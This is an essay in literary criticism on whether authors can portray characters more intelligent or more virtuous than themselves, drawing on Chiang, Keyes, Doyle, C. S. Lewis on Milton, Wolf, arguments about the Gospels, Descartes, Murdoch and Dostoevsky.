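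Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is a hard test of these methods. Leon Greco, a hologram designer, suffers brain damage when he nearly drowns. Doctors give him an experimental drug, hormone K, which repairs the damage and then keeps making him more intelligent. Leon tells the story himself, so Chiang can't follow Vinge's advice to keep the superior mind offstage.

For much of the story, Chiang doesn't need to match Leon's intelligence. Leon evades government agents, and an author with time can plan an escape that the hero improvises. As Leon's intelligence grows further, such methods are no longer enough. According to Rec League's *Understand*, a reader's recommendation, he sees patterns and connections everywhere, gains control of his bodily functions and invents a language to think in. Readers learn what the language is for but never see a thought expressed in it. In the end Leon fights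 Reynolds, a second man whom the drug has enhanced, and Reynolds kills him with a single spoken word. The word works because Reynolds had arranged for Leon to perceive certain harmless things beforehand, which now combine in his mind and destroy it. An author can plant resources early for a character to use later, and here Reynolds does the planting himself. Chiang explains the principle, but neither he nor anyone else has a set of perceptions that would do this to a person.

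"Understand" is nonetheless a convincing story. The reviewer at David's Book World wrote that it made him begin to see why Chiang is acclaimed. Kowal's practice may partly explain why the story convinces, since readers who have watched Leon reason well at a human level are ready to believe in the levels above it. A reader with relevant knowledge can be harder to satisfy. In Bowdoin College's *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand*, a student who enjoyed the story disputes its account of how the hormone makes Leon so intelligent.

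Daniel Keyes made it easier for himself to write a genius in "Flowers for Algernon", which he published as a story in 1959 and expanded into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, writes progress reports after an operation that greatly raises his intelligence. His spelling and grammar improve first, then his ideas, and eventually he loses all of these gains. For most of his rise, Charlie is at levels that Keyes had passed through himself, and the childlike early reports make the later ones look brilliant by contrast. At his peak, Charlie discovers that artificially raised intelligence deteriorates at a rate proportional to the size of the increase. Keyes presents this finding without the research behind it. Scalia recommends that writers do exactly this, giving the conclusion and leaving out the equation. The finding is weak evidence of Charlie's genius, because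 anyone can write down a law of that form, but it matters to the plot because Charlie learns from it that he is going to lose everything.

### The closed plot

Edgar Allan Poe, who created the first famous fictional detective, C. Auguste Dupin, didn't think the stories proved much about Dupin. In *Edgar Allan Poe to Phillip P. Cooke*, an 1846 letter, he said that people thought the tales "more ingenious than they are". He asked what was ingenious about unravelling a web that the author had woven for that purpose. He thought readers were confusing Dupin's ingenuity with the writer's.

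Holmes benefits from the same confusion. When he first meets Watson he infers, from a tanned face and a stiffly held arm among other things, that Watson is an army doctor back from Afghanistan. As an essay in TheArticle points out, this is a chain of probable steps, not a valid deduction. If a chain has five steps, each 80% likely to be right given the ones before it, the conclusion is right about a third of the time. Holmes is right because Doyle had already decided that Watson had been in Afghanistan. In a 1900 interview, quoted in another instalment of Black Gate's *The Public Life of Sherlock Holmes*, Doyle said he was tired of detectives who succeed by luck and wanted one who reasoned everything out. He did give Holmes reasons, but Holmes still needs a great deal of luck, which Yudkowsky's third artifice hides.

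Bell had no author to make his deductions come out right, and he could have been wrong in front of his students. He told How that the "whole trick is much easier than it appears at first", because accents, gaits and calluses do reveal people's backgrounds, and he described telling a man who claimed to be a soldier that the man had been a sailor in his boyhood. Doyle did badly when he had no control over the answer. Steven Dutch, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay, recalls that Doyle believed the escape artist Harry Houdini could dematerialise, even after Houdini told him that he used ordinary conjuring methods. Some believers in the paranormal have argued that a man rational enough to create Holmes must have had good grounds for his spiritualism. This argument fails for the reason Poe gave, since Doyle never had to find out who committed Holmes's crimes.

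Poe's objection seems right about outcomes, but it is weaker against the detective's reasoning. The author still had to devise the puzzle, and Poe allowed that his tales were ingenious. A reader can also stop before the last page and ask whether the clues favour the detective's answer over the alternatives. Doyle once bet his wife a shilling that she wouldn't guess the solution of a new story before the end. The bet tested whether the puzzle was hard, not whether the clues supported the solution, and an arbitrary solution would have been the easiest way to win. For Holmes to deserve credit, readers have to miss the answer and then agree that they should have seen it.

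### Ideas out of reach

The calculation about 60 hours assumed a 5% chance of success in every hour. If the true chance is zero, it is still zero after a lifetime, as with Vinge's dog and its thousand years. People differ in which problems they can solve at all. *Returns to intelligence* describes a man called Drake who worked on a hard puzzle by lying on a couch and staring into space for two hours. He slept, stared for another hour the next morning, and then wrote down the solution, which others confirmed by trying it on a copy of the puzzle. Most people could not do this in their heads in three hours, and three hundred probably wouldn't help, because the difficulty is partly how much they can hold in mind at once. But an author can use pencil and paper, and may solve such a problem by writing down what Drake could remember.

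An author with patience and notes may be able to work out a cleverer person's idea if it can be broken into steps that the author could take one at a time. Otherwise, the author has to borrow the idea from someone who has had it, as Kowal borrowed from von Braun.

Authors often can't tell whether a problem needs more time or is beyond them. Suppose an author thinks it equally likely that a problem is out of reach or that each hour of work has a 5% chance of solving it. After 60 hours without success, the author should be about 96% sure that it is out of reach. It then makes sense to write about a different problem. Readers never hear about the one the author dropped, so they only see the character succeed.

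An author can also miss something that was within reach all along. School geometry is enough to work out which way Holmes's bicycle was going. A bicycle's back wheel always points at the place where the front wheel touches the ground. A line drawn forwards from any point on a curving back track, in the direction the wheel was pointing, therefore meets the front track at a fixed distance, the length between the wheels. A line drawn backwards generally doesn't. Holmes ought to notice this kind of thing. Doyle could have spent as long on it as he liked, but he thought he already had the answer.

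## The view that a better person cannot be written from the inside

Extra time can help an author devise a clever plan for a character, but it is less obvious how it would help the author write a saint. C. S. Lewis (1942), an Oxford literary scholar and a Christian, argued in *A Preface to Paradise Lost* that the obstacle is the author's own character. He wanted to explain why Satan is the best-drawn figure in *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's epic about the fall of Adam and Eve. To write someone worse than themselves, he said, authors need only let loose in imagination the bad passions they normally restrain. To write someone better, "all you can do is to take the best moments you have had" and imagine them lasting longer and showing more consistently in the character's actions.

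On this view, characters worse than their author are easy to write because nearly everyone feels envy and spite, and most people hold them back most of the time. An author writing an envious character already knows the feeling and only has to imagine giving in to it. Lewis thought this came as a relief, because people are tired of restraining themselves.

Authors can imagine people somewhat better than themselves by extending their own best moments. Someone who is patient on good days can imagine being patient every day. But an author who has never forgiven a serious injury has no such moment to extend. That author can describe what a forgiving woman says and does, but has to guess what she feels. She may be fighting down her anger, may have stopped being angry years ago, or may never have thought that anyone owed her an apology. Lewis thought that authors who guess at this make mistakes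 that reveal their own shortcomings. For example, a novelist who believes that generous people enjoy gratitude will write a benefactor who enjoys it.

According to Vinge's Law, an author can't work out the moves a smarter character would make. Lewis allows that authors can supply a good character's words and deeds "in a purely external fashion", but he thinks all but a few writers lack the experience behind them.

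Sometimes the author doesn't know how the good deed would turn out either. In *Paradise Lost* Eve eats the forbidden fruit first, and Adam eats it too because he can't bear to lose her. Lewis asks what would have happened if Adam had rebuked Eve and then pleaded with God on her behalf. He says Milton never tells us because Milton did not know. Milton could have let Adam make the better choice, but Milton would then have had to decide how a perfectly good God would answer.

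Satan has the same trouble as the writers Lewis describes. Speaking from his throne in Hell, he reasons that subjects envy their ruler wherever there is anything worth envying, so only the ruler of Hell is safe. It never occurs to him that the loyal angels might love to obey. Lewis compares him with Napoleon, who wondered after his fall what Wellington would do next, assuming that he would never be content to return to private life. Both tried to predict other people from their own motives. Lewis writes that "Heaven understands Hell and Hell does not understand Heaven." The claim that good people understand bad ones is plausible for common vices, which good people have usually had to resist, but less so for rare ones. A gentle person may understand a torturer's feelings no better than a saint's.

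### Milton's Satan and Milton's God

Lewis guessed that if a hundred poets told Milton's story, Satan would be the best character in ninety of the poems. But he had only Milton's poem to examine closely, and other critics had explained its Satan differently. *C. S. Lewis and Satan* (Urban, 2019) recounts William Blake's remark that Milton was "of the Devil's party without knowing it". Percy Shelley thought Satan morally better than Milton's God, because Satan persists under torture while God torments a beaten enemy from complete safety. On their view, Satan is vivid because Milton secretly sympathised with him, whereas Lewis thought any fallen human being would have had the material for such a character.

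Satan would be vivid under either explanation, so the quality of the portrait can't show which is right. The order of composition slightly favors Lewis's explanation. Milton conceived Satan's despairing soliloquy in Book 4, and wrote part of it, before he wrote the first two books, where Satan is most impressive. He therefore seems to have planned Satan's decline from the start, rather than adding it after finding that he had made Satan too attractive.

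Satan also has advantages unrelated to Milton's passions. *Satan*, a guide to the character from Christ's College, Cambridge, points out that Satan dominates Books 1 and 2 with long speeches. Later the angel Raphael reports his words, and by Book 10 he can only hiss. Readers who admire him mostly admire the books in which he speaks at length. The guide also quotes the critic John Carey, who finds "depth" in Satan because Milton's presentation of him is ambivalent. Satan remembers having been a splendid angel, and some of his best lines come from regret. Regret requires a conscience, so an author could not create it merely by releasing pride and malice.

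Milton's God has had few admirers. Alexander Pope complained in a verse epistle of 1737 (in Poetry Foundation's *Imitations of Horace*) that in Milton "God the Father turns a school divine", meaning an academic theologian. In Book 3 God explains that he made human beings able to stand but free to fall, and that his foreknowledge did not cause their fall. Milton believed this, but God sounds like a man defending himself against a charge, and it is hard to imagine why a perfect being would feel the need to. Milton apparently knew the doctrines but had no idea what it would be like to be the God they describe.

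Urban reads the asymmetry as Lewis's implicit explanation of why God comes off worse than Satan. But when Lewis discusses God directly, he blames Milton's lack of "poetical prudence". Milton's God laughs at his enemies and serves the angels nectar in vessels of pearl and diamond, details that invite readers to judge him as they would a human host. Lewis thought that even a theologically worse God would have escaped criticism if Milton had kept him awesome and vague. He admired the line in which God's robes appear dark from too much light.

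This is close to John Campbell's advice to keep the superman offstage. It also fits the asymmetry better than Lewis indicated, since vagueness would help most if no author could write the character's inner life. Still, God is a poor test of whether authors can write better *people*. He is also infinite, and more powerful and knowledgeable than Milton, and any of these differences might explain why the portrayal failed. Lewis also thought Milton portrayed the Messiah, who is presumably as good as the Father, much more successfully, largely through the majesty of what he does in the war in Heaven.

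Adam and Eve before the fall are a fairer test, because they are human and, on Milton's premises, better than he was. Lewis thought Milton failed when he described their lovemaking, because readers have to imagine something both like and unlike anything a fallen person could feel. He wished Milton had admitted that this was beyond him. But he thought Adam would be better company than Satan, and compared what they talk about. Adam discusses the stars, dreams, birds, his plans for the next day and Eve's beauty. Satan returns to his own position, usually within about a dozen lines of starting to speak. An author can show much of a character's goodness through what the character pays attention to. Milton was a curious man himself, so in Adam's conversation he may be prolonging his own best moments.

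### Calm people and bored audiences

In the *Republic*, Plato gives a different reason from Lewis's for why poets neglect wise characters. Socrates says that when people meet misfortune, reason tells them to take stock, as a player does after a bad throw of the dice, and to do whatever is best now, while another part of them wants to go over their troubles and howl. Poets find plenty of material in the howling. A "wise and calm temperament" is hard to imitate because it is nearly always the same, and a festival crowd wouldn't appreciate the imitation because the state of mind is strange to them. A poet who wants to be popular will therefore choose the passionate character.

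Neither difficulty depends on the poet's own virtue, because a wise poet would still have little change of mood to work with and would write for the same crowd.

Plato himself got around the problem in the *Phaedo*, where Socrates calmly drinks the poison while his friends weep. The scene is emotional even though its hero shows little feeling. But Plato had known Socrates and didn't have to invent him.

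The French philosopher Simone Weil thought that art reverses the appeal of good and evil. ArtsJournal's *OGIC lost and found* (2004), a blog post, gives two versions of her remark. In an essay published in January 1944, a few months after her death, she wrote that real good is always fresh and surprising and real evil is monotonous, but that "fictional good is boring and flat" while fictional evil is varied and full of charm. The other version concludes that imaginative literature is either boring or immoral, unless the power of art brings it over to the side of reality, which only geniuses can manage. That version comes from *Gravity and Grace*, her friend Gustave Thibon's selection from her notebooks. The notebook form may explain why she asserts the reversal without much argument.

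Lewis agreed in part. He thought Satan interesting to read about but utterly boring to be, much as Miss Bates, the talkative spinster in Jane Austen's *Emma*, entertains readers and wearies her neighbours. If that is right, an exciting villain is partly inaccurate, because the author has left out most of the tedium. Lewis's claim that characters worse than their author are easy to write then looks less secure, since authors may find it easy to make evil enjoyable to read about but rarely portray it accurately.

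### Whether goodness is dull in itself

Perhaps fictional saints are dull because authors have drawn them accurately. In *Moral Saints*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) defined a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She argued that a person who always does the morally best thing has little time for anything else. Someone who spends every spare hour feeding the hungry has no time to learn the oboe. Sider's teaching handout, *Wolf on Moral Saints*, calls this the "crowding out" criticism, since the moral virtues leave no room for the nonmoral ones. Wit, taste and odd enthusiasms are a large part of what makes characters enjoyable, and Wolf's saint would have few of them.

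If Wolf is right, becoming a better person would not help an author, because even a saint's honest novel about a saint would be dull. Augustine's *Confessions* offers some support. The Church regards Augustine as a saint, so he knew sainthood from the inside if anyone did, yet the book's best-known episode is his theft of pears with friends for the pleasure of stealing.

The philosopher Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that actual saints were nothing like the ones Wolf described. The people we first think of as saints, such as Francis of Assisi, fascinated almost everyone who dealt with them. They were sometimes controversial but "rarely dull". If Adams is right, authors who write dull saints have missed something about real ones, as Lewis and Weil would expect.

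Adams's evidence is weaker than it looks, because boring saints are less likely to come to mind. The people who do come to mind may also not meet Wolf's definition. Francis preached to birds, for example, and it would be hard to show that this was the morally best thing he could have done at the time. Wolf and Adams can therefore both be right, since a person who maximises the good in every action might be tedious, while a person who loves God and other people without reserve might be captivating. An author is at fault for a dull saint only if the saint is of the second kind, because the first kind would be dull whoever wrote it. Most writers who set out to create an admirable character presumably want the second kind.

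### Whether evil is easy

In *Why Evil Characters Are Hard, And So Are Good Characters*, published in The American Conservative, the critic Noah Millman denies that villains are easy to write, arguing that any successful character is extremely difficult to write. He compares the idea that an author need only release some pent-up wickedness to the idea that a film need only show a little skin to be a hit. He also lists good characters who are far from boring, including Dorothea Brooke in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, Leopold Bloom in James Joyce's *Ulysses* and John Ames, the elderly minister in Marilynne Robinson's *Gilead*. Admirers of Dostoevsky would add his good men.

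The list doesn't refute Lewis, because he allowed for a few exceptional writers, and anyone would count Eliot and Joyce among them. We also don't know that these characters are better than their authors. A counterexample requires an author who falls short of the character in some virtue, and we can't judge that from literary merit.

Millman is more persuasive about villains. Shakespeare's Iago needs a plan that will destroy Othello, and malice alone isn't enough to produce one. Lewis's own account of Milton's Eve shows how much else is involved. After eating the fruit, she reflects that it may kill her and that Adam might then live happily with another woman. She decides that he must eat it too, and congratulates herself on how much she loves him. Lewis says that this is murder, and that readers tend to miss it because Eve doesn't notice it herself. Milton had to understand how people hide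 their motives from themselves, and to write the passage so that it deceived readers too. Lewis could reply that Milton knew about self-deception from experience, as everyone does, but that explains only where he found the material, not how he used it so well. Release may also be easy only for authors with something to release, since language models trained to be helpful are weak at playing villains.

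Millman also objects to Lewis's way of talking about virtues as things people possess. He prefers to think of people as exercising virtues, and mentions Huckleberry Finn, who believes he will go to hell for deciding to help Jim, a runaway slave, while readers think he is a hero. To write Huck from the inside, Mark Twain didn't need to know how it feels to be conscious of great virtue, because Huck doesn't think he is virtuous. Lewis seems to assume that a much better person's mind would be unfamiliar to the author. Huck's mind is full of ordinary fear, loyalty and bad theology, and he is good because of what he does when they conflict. Some good people may be like that, and an author could write them using thoughts and feelings he already knows. The asymmetry would still hold for people whose feelings have changed as well as their actions, such as someone who no longer wants revenge.

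### The Gospels as evidence

Several writers have used the claim that authors cannot invent someone better than themselves to argue that Jesus existed, or at least that his character was much as the Gospels describe it. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau has a country priest from Savoy make this argument. The priest compares Socrates, who died without pain among his friends, with Jesus, who died in torment and prayed for his executioners. He concludes that anyone capable of inventing such a man would be more astonishing than the man himself. But he also says that the Gospels contain things no reasonable person could believe.

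Theodore Parker, an American Unitarian minister, put the argument more briefly in *A Discourse of Matters Pertaining to Religion* (1842). "It takes a Newton to forge a Newton", he wrote, and only a Jesus could have fabricated a Jesus. John Stuart Mill, who was not a Christian, agreed in an essay on theism published posthumously in 1874. He granted that the disciples could have added any number of miracles to the story, but he did not believe that Galilean fishermen could have invented Jesus's sayings or imagined his character, and he thought Paul's temperament was quite unsuited to it.

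The Gospels depict a man of extraordinary goodness, and all three argue that he must have been real. In their view, people can invent only as much goodness as they have, and the disciples had less than the man they described.

Lewis's asymmetry is too weak to support this argument. He allowed that authors can depict unfamiliar virtues from the outside, and the Gospels depict Jesus almost entirely that way, reporting what he said and did and only occasionally mentioning his pity, anger or dread. So the argument has to rest on his sayings, because somebody had to think of them.

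Parker's comparison with Newton makes this view look easier to defend than it is. A forger of Newton's *Principia* would have to produce proofs that work, and so would have to be a great mathematician. But a person can see in an hour of clear thinking that we should love our enemies and then go on hating them for years. Conan Doyle fell short of Holmes's maxims in the same way. The disciples could also draw on Leviticus, which says to love your neighbour, and Proverbs, which says to feed a hungry enemy.

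The argument also needs a measure of how good the portrait is. Rousseau, Parker and Mill all grew up in societies that had been learning morality from the Gospels for well over a thousand years, so they would naturally find that the Gospels came close to their ideal. This makes their astonishment weaker evidence than a mathematician's astonishment at Newton, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

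### Descartes and the intricate machine

René Descartes had used an argument of the same form to prove the existence of God. In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), he claims that a cause must contain at least as much reality, or perfection, as its effect. Something cold, for example, cannot make itself hot. Applying this principle to ideas, he argues that the idea of an infinitely perfect being represents more perfection than any finite mind contains, so a finite mind could not have produced it unaided. It must have come from a being that really is infinitely perfect. Parker's argument is very close to this, with the portrait of Jesus in place of the idea of God and the disciples in place of the finite mind.

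Johannes Caterus, a Dutch priest, objected that an idea's content is not a real thing in the world and so doesn't need a cause. Descartes replied with the example of someone who has an idea of a very intricate machine. He argued that saying the machine exists only in that person's mind doesn't explain why they have the idea when others don't. The person may have seen such a machine, studied mechanics thoroughly, or been clever enough to invent it without help.

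The reply seems right but incomplete. The sayings in the Gospels need an explanation, and calling them fiction doesn't provide one. But Descartes's example leaves three explanations open, and the argument from the Gospels has to rule out two of them. Rousseau, Parker and Mill focus on denying that the disciples were moral geniuses. They say much less about whether the writers drew on a long tradition of moral thought, which corresponds to studying mechanics in Descartes's example.

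Descartes would not have endorsed the argument. His scale of reality has only a few levels, with infinite substance above finite substances and finite substances above their qualities. A saint and a fisherman are both finite substances, so the principle does not stop the fisherman from inventing the saint. In the same Meditation, Descartes says he could have put together his ideas of other people and of angels from his ideas of himself, physical things and God, even if no other people or angels existed.

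Another objection, which Descartes's friend Marin Mersenne collected from various theologians and philosophers, closely resembles Lewis's account. It holds that a person with some small degree of perfection can imagine adding to it without limit, and so arrive at the idea of God without God's help. Lewis's authors do something similar when they prolong their best moments. Descartes answered that people could not recognise what they lack unless they already had an idea of something more perfect to compare themselves with. Whether or not this helps to prove that God exists, it counts against the view that authors cannot imagine anyone better than themselves. An author who is ashamed of holding a grudge already has some idea of a person who would have let it go.

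### Many authors

Parker asked what *man* could have fabricated a Jesus, but most scholars think that people passed on sayings and stories by word of mouth for decades before several writers, working in Greek, selected and arranged them into the Gospels. Matthew and Luke drew on Mark and probably also on a collection of sayings. So no single person had to think of all of whatever was added to the memories of Jesus.

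A group can sustain a level of wisdom that its members reach only in their best moments. Suppose a hundred people each say one profound thing in their lives, and later generations attribute all hundred sayings to the same teacher. The teacher will seem far wiser than any of the contributors, although none of them said anything beyond their own ability. Something like this happened with King Solomon. The biblical book of Proverbs carries his name, but it attributes some sections to other people, and one part closely resembles an older Egyptian work.

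Somebody still has to choose which sayings to keep, because otherwise the hundred good ones would be lost among thousands of poor ones. So the people who pass the sayings on must be able to recognise moral insight that they could not have produced. Rousseau can hardly deny that people have this ability, because he recognises that the Gospels describe someone better than he is and expects his readers to recognise it too. It is hard to see why first-century storytellers would have lacked an ability that eighteenth-century readers had.

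Defenders of the argument can answer that a crowd of contributors would not produce a single voice. Rousseau's priest finds it harder to believe that several men agreed to invent the story than that one man lived it, and Mill thought the sayings bore the stamp of one original mind. This is probably the defenders' best point. Proverbs is wise but gives no impression of a person called Solomon, whereas the parables do seem to come from someone in particular. A distinctive teacher whose followers remembered him and elaborated on what he said would explain that well, and most historians accept that there was such a teacher, but this leaves open how much of the goodness was his.

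Mill's view of the Gospel of John makes it harder to tell whether Jesus's words were invented. Mill dismissed Jesus's long speeches there about his relation to the Father as borrowings from Greek philosophy that anyone at the time could have picked up. If he was right, a writer invented them, and millions of Christians have found them entirely in character. The same may be true of the story of the woman caught in adultery, in which Jesus tells her accusers that whoever is without sin should throw the first stone. The passage is missing from the earliest surviving manuscripts of John, and most scholars think that someone added it later. It may preserve a real memory, or an unknown Christian may have made it up. Many readers think it is the most characteristic thing Jesus ever did, and would think so whether or not it happened.

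## The view that goodness can be depicted without being possessed

Nobody knows who wrote the story of the woman caught in adultery, so nobody can say whether its author was less merciful than the Jesus in it. Dostoevsky is easier to compare with his characters, because many of his letters survive. In August 1879 he wrote to Pobedonostsev from Ems, a German spa, that he had sent off the book about Zosima. Zosima teaches people to love others even in their sins, and says that people cannot judge a criminal until they recognise that they are just as guilty. In the same letter Dostoevsky called the other visitors riff-raff, complained that half of them were Jews, and claimed that Jewish influence was taking over Germany.

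Zosima is clearly better than Dostoevsky, at least in charity towards strangers. Lewis's asymmetry leaves some room for this, since he thought authors could prolong their own best moments or describe a virtue from outside. But Zosima is so much better than Dostoevsky appears in that letter that the gap needs explaining. Dostoevsky may have been a better man when he was writing than when he was staying in a spa town. He may have shown Zosima's goodness mainly through its effect on other people. Or he may have copied people he admired without fully understanding what made them good.

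### The author at the desk

The American critic Wayne Booth, in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), used the term "implied author" for the person readers infer behind a book, who is different from the narrator. Huckleberry Finn tells his own story and thinks he is wicked, but readers infer an author who disagrees with him. They infer this from choices such as which events to include and which characters to make ridiculous. The Estonian dictionary portal Sõnaveeb quotes Booth describing the implied author as "the sum of his own choices". The theologian Schubert Ogden, in a notebook page titled *On the Concept of "Implied Author"*, quotes a stronger claim, that the real writer creates "a superior version of himself" while creating the work.

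Novelists may be able to depict goodness they don't possess because they can revise what they write. A novelist who writes a spiteful remark can delete it the next morning, which he couldn't do if he had said it at dinner. Nobody is insulting him while he writes, and he has time to notice that he has been unfair to a character. He can therefore apply values that he holds but often fails to live by. Dostoevsky threw away most of his first attempt at *The Idiot* because it displeased him, but he couldn't undo his gambling in the summer of 1867, when he lost money that he and his young wife needed to live on.

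The same conditions make it easy to be virtuous while writing. A novelist can have a character give away a fortune without parting with any money. The implied author can show good judgement and sympathy but never has to make a sacrifice.

The superior self an author presents may also be an act. Booth suggested that a novelist's only sincere moments might be those he spends writing, but he also warned that Henry Fielding might have invented the wise, urbane narrator of *Tom Jones* with as much detachment as the cynical narrator of *Jonathan Wild*. The term "implied author" leaves open whether the superior self is sincere or invented. According to Kindt and Müller, who have traced the term's history, Booth presented his interpretations as observations about the text but used so much outside material that critics suspected him of relying on the real author's intentions. He later admitted that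 he had stated his position only implicitly. If the implied author is only an impression readers form, then calling it superior means that the book is convincing. It can explain how a flawed person writes a good character only if the real person was better in some way while writing.

Iris Murdoch, a philosopher and novelist, explained how that might happen. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she argued that the main obstacle to goodness is the self, which surrounds people with flattering and consoling fantasies that stop them seeing what is there. Her remedy is attention, Simone Weil's term for a patient and just regard for something other than oneself. Murdoch's best-known example is a mother who thinks her son has married a vulgar, noisy, juvenile girl. The mother always behaves perfectly, but she suspects that she is snobbish and jealous, so she makes herself look again and comes to see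 her daughter-in-law as simple, cheerful and youthful. Murdoch thinks the mother has done something morally good, even though her conduct has not changed.

Murdoch thought that good artists need the same discipline. A novelist who uses characters to settle scores or to feel important will distort them. Dostoevsky's treatment of Ivan supports her, because he was unusually fair to a character whose ideas he opposed. He considered those ideas a danger to Russia and thought it a public duty to refute them. Yet he gave Ivan the most powerful argument he could find, and told Pobedonostsev that he had described Ivan's denial as strongly as he felt it himself.

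Dostoevsky wasn't fair to everyone. The Poles in *The Brothers Karamazov* are pompous card cheats. Late in the novel, a girl asks Alyosha, Ivan's saintly younger brother, whether it is true that Jews steal children and kill them at Easter. Alyosha says he doesn't know. A good man would have told her it was a lie, and nothing suggests that Dostoevsky meant the answer as a fault in Alyosha. The prejudice in the letter from Ems was still there after all his revisions, and Dostoevsky gave it to the character he most wanted readers to love.

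Murdoch can explain this as a failure of attention. She also accepted, in *The Fire and the Sun* (1977), that good artists can be bad men whose virtue exists only in their work. This makes her theory hard to test, because often the only evidence that an author was unselfish while writing is that the book is good. The safer conclusion is that writing lets authors make fuller use of values they already have. An author who is often spiteful but knows that spite is wrong can write a character who isn't spiteful, though even years of revision may not correct a wrong that the author doesn't recognize.

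### Goodness seen by others

In January 1868, while working on a new version of *The Idiot*, Dostoevsky wrote to his niece Sofia Ivanova that its main idea was to portray "a positively beautiful man". Loseff and Leys discuss this translation in a 1998 exchange in the *New York Review of Books*. The Russian adjective can mean both "beautiful" and "excellent", and Rossanda's *The Defeat of Goodness* gives the phrase as "a positively good person". Dostoevsky thought that nothing was harder to portray, and that every writer who had tried had failed.

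Dostoevsky did see partial successes and tried to explain them. He considered Don Quixote the most complete good character in Christian literature, but only because he was also ridiculous. He thought Charles Dickens's Mr Pickwick was a weaker example of the same thing. Jean Valjean, the former convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, won sympathy through his misfortunes and society's injustice to him. Dostoevsky concluded that humour works by arousing compassion for good people whom others mock and who don't know their own worth.

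This gives an author a practical way to avoid writing a prig. A character who knows he is admirable soon becomes hard to admire. If he doesn't know it and other people laugh at him, readers do the admiring themselves, and the author never has to describe what it is like to be so good. Prince Myshkin, the hero of *The Idiot*, arrives in Petersburg from a Swiss clinic with his belongings in a small bundle. He tells strangers whatever he is thinking, and at a grand party he breaks a Chinese vase that he has been warned about. When an ambitious clerk called Ganya slaps him, Myshkin reproaches him only by saying that he will be very ashamed of it, and Ganya later comes to apologise. Readers learn about Myshkin largely by seeing what happens to people after they deal with him.

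Comic innocence seems to make goodness easier to portray at the expense of wisdom, so an author who wants a character to be wise as well as good needs more than a holy fool. Myshkin pities one woman and loves another, and can't choose between them. A rival murders the first, the second makes a disastrous marriage, and Myshkin loses his mind. Don Quixote also lacks wisdom. He stops a farmer from flogging a shepherd boy, then rides away satisfied, and the farmer flogs the boy much harder. When they next meet, the boy begs Don Quixote never to help him again, even if he sees him being torn to pieces.

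The poet W. H. Auden thought that comedy was essential to portraying a saint, and gave a religious reason in *The Dyer's Hand And Other Essays* (1962). Christ told ordinary people to be perfect. Someone who believes that this command applies to him has to find himself funny, because he is plainly not Christ and could take himself seriously only by forgetting that. Auden compared Don Quixote with King Lear, who goes mad because he is too vain to accept that he has lost his power. Don Quixote thinks windmills are giants, but his delusions don't flatter him. He knows that he is past fifty and penniless, and that he has failed at everything he set out to do. He also loves his companion, Sancho Panza, and has no illusions about him. For Auden this makes his madness holy, and readers infer that Don Quixote is a saint from his lack of vanity and his friendship with Sancho.

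Readers who see Don Quixote as a saint may be inferring more than Cervantes intended. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review argues that Cervantes conceived the knight as a bitter joke against his own heroic ideals, and that the character then outgrew the plan. If so, Cervantes depicted a saint without trying to be one or even to write one. But a reader can see only a lunatic without misreading any particular sentence, so some of the sainthood probably comes from readers like Auden.

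Auden himself doubted that the method could succeed completely. In *Anthropological Poetics*, a study of Auden's heroes, James quotes Auden's conclusion in a 1949 essay that "the saint cannot be presented aesthetically". Auden's reason is that a character in a book has to be interesting all the time, which isn't required of a real saint. He thinks Don Quixote has to die soon after recovering his sanity because he is no longer interesting enough to write about. James objects that a religious hero should surely be interesting, and perhaps recognisable too.

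Auden gave a better reason for doubt in his later book, where he pointed out that envy lies in the motive rather than the act, and that an act done out of envy can look exactly like an act of love. The same is true of generosity. A novel can show a man giving his coat to a beggar, but he might have given it out of kindness, guilt or a wish to impress someone, and the author must either say which or let readers guess.

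A witness who knows a character well can help readers guess what he is like. Auden noted that a valet learns what his master is like because the master reveals himself with every order. In Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*, Passepartout thinks his employer, Phileas Fogg, is a just but unfeeling machine. Then Fogg risks losing an enormous bet to rescue a widow whom priests are about to burn on her husband's funeral pyre. When a detective later tells Passepartout that Fogg is a bank robber, Passepartout doesn't believe it and says he wouldn't betray Fogg even if it were true. Verne tells readers almost nothing about what Fogg feels, but they trust Fogg because Passepartout, who had good reason to think him heartless, has changed his mind.

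Dostoevsky made Alyosha the witness for Zosima. The monk's life and teachings appear as a manuscript that Alyosha, his favourite novice, put together from memory after Zosima's death, combining their last conversation with earlier ones. The style is elevated and nothing in it discredits Zosima, as one would expect from a devoted pupil. That devotion also makes Alyosha a weaker witness than Passepartout, who starts out unimpressed and has to be won over.

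The events in the manuscript are better evidence than its tone. As a young officer, Zosima hits his servant in the face on the evening before a duel. He wakes up ashamed and bows to the ground to beg the man's forgiveness. At the duel he lets his opponent fire first, then throws his own pistol away and apologises. An author can write this without being a saint, because most people know how it feels to wake up ashamed. What Zosima feels forty years later, when peasants travel for days to see him, is much further from ordinary experience, and Dostoevsky mostly describes the peasants instead. Readers supply Zosima's feelings from their own idea of holiness. This can make him very convincing to readers who disagree about what holiness is, but it gives them little help in working out what he would do in a case the book doesn't cover.

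### Whether Zosima answers Ivan

Ivan's objection to the suffering of children doesn't depend on denying God. Even if everyone is reconciled at the end of time, he tells Alyosha, a mother has no right to forgive her child's torturer on the child's behalf. He would rather return his ticket to that harmony.

Zosima comes closest to this subject when he remembers hearing the Book of Job in church as a boy. God allows Satan to kill Job's children, and later gives him new ones. Zosima wonders how Job could love the new children while remembering the old, and answers that old grief gradually turns into quiet joy. Kruszelnicki (2017), surveying critics who find Zosima a weak opponent for Ivan, quotes Harold Bloom's verdict that this is one of the feeblest readings of Job in the history of theodicy, the attempt to reconcile God's goodness with evil. Bloom objected particularly to the replacement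 children. Zosima's reading does fail as a reply to Ivan, who was arguing on behalf of the children who suffer, because Job's recovery does nothing for those who died.

Other critics think that the book was never meant to win an argument. As VoegelinView describes their position, Zosima and Alyosha refute Ivan indirectly and by example. Nathan Rosen, whom The Mallard quotes, compared Zosima's story to a treasured old church icon. First Things' *Literary Icon* (2011) agrees that Dostoevsky offered an icon in place of an argument. It also reports a less friendly explanation from William Leatherbarrow, who thought that realistic novels are good at analyzing experience but bad at affirming an ideal, so Dostoevsky had to turn to something more like a poetic image.

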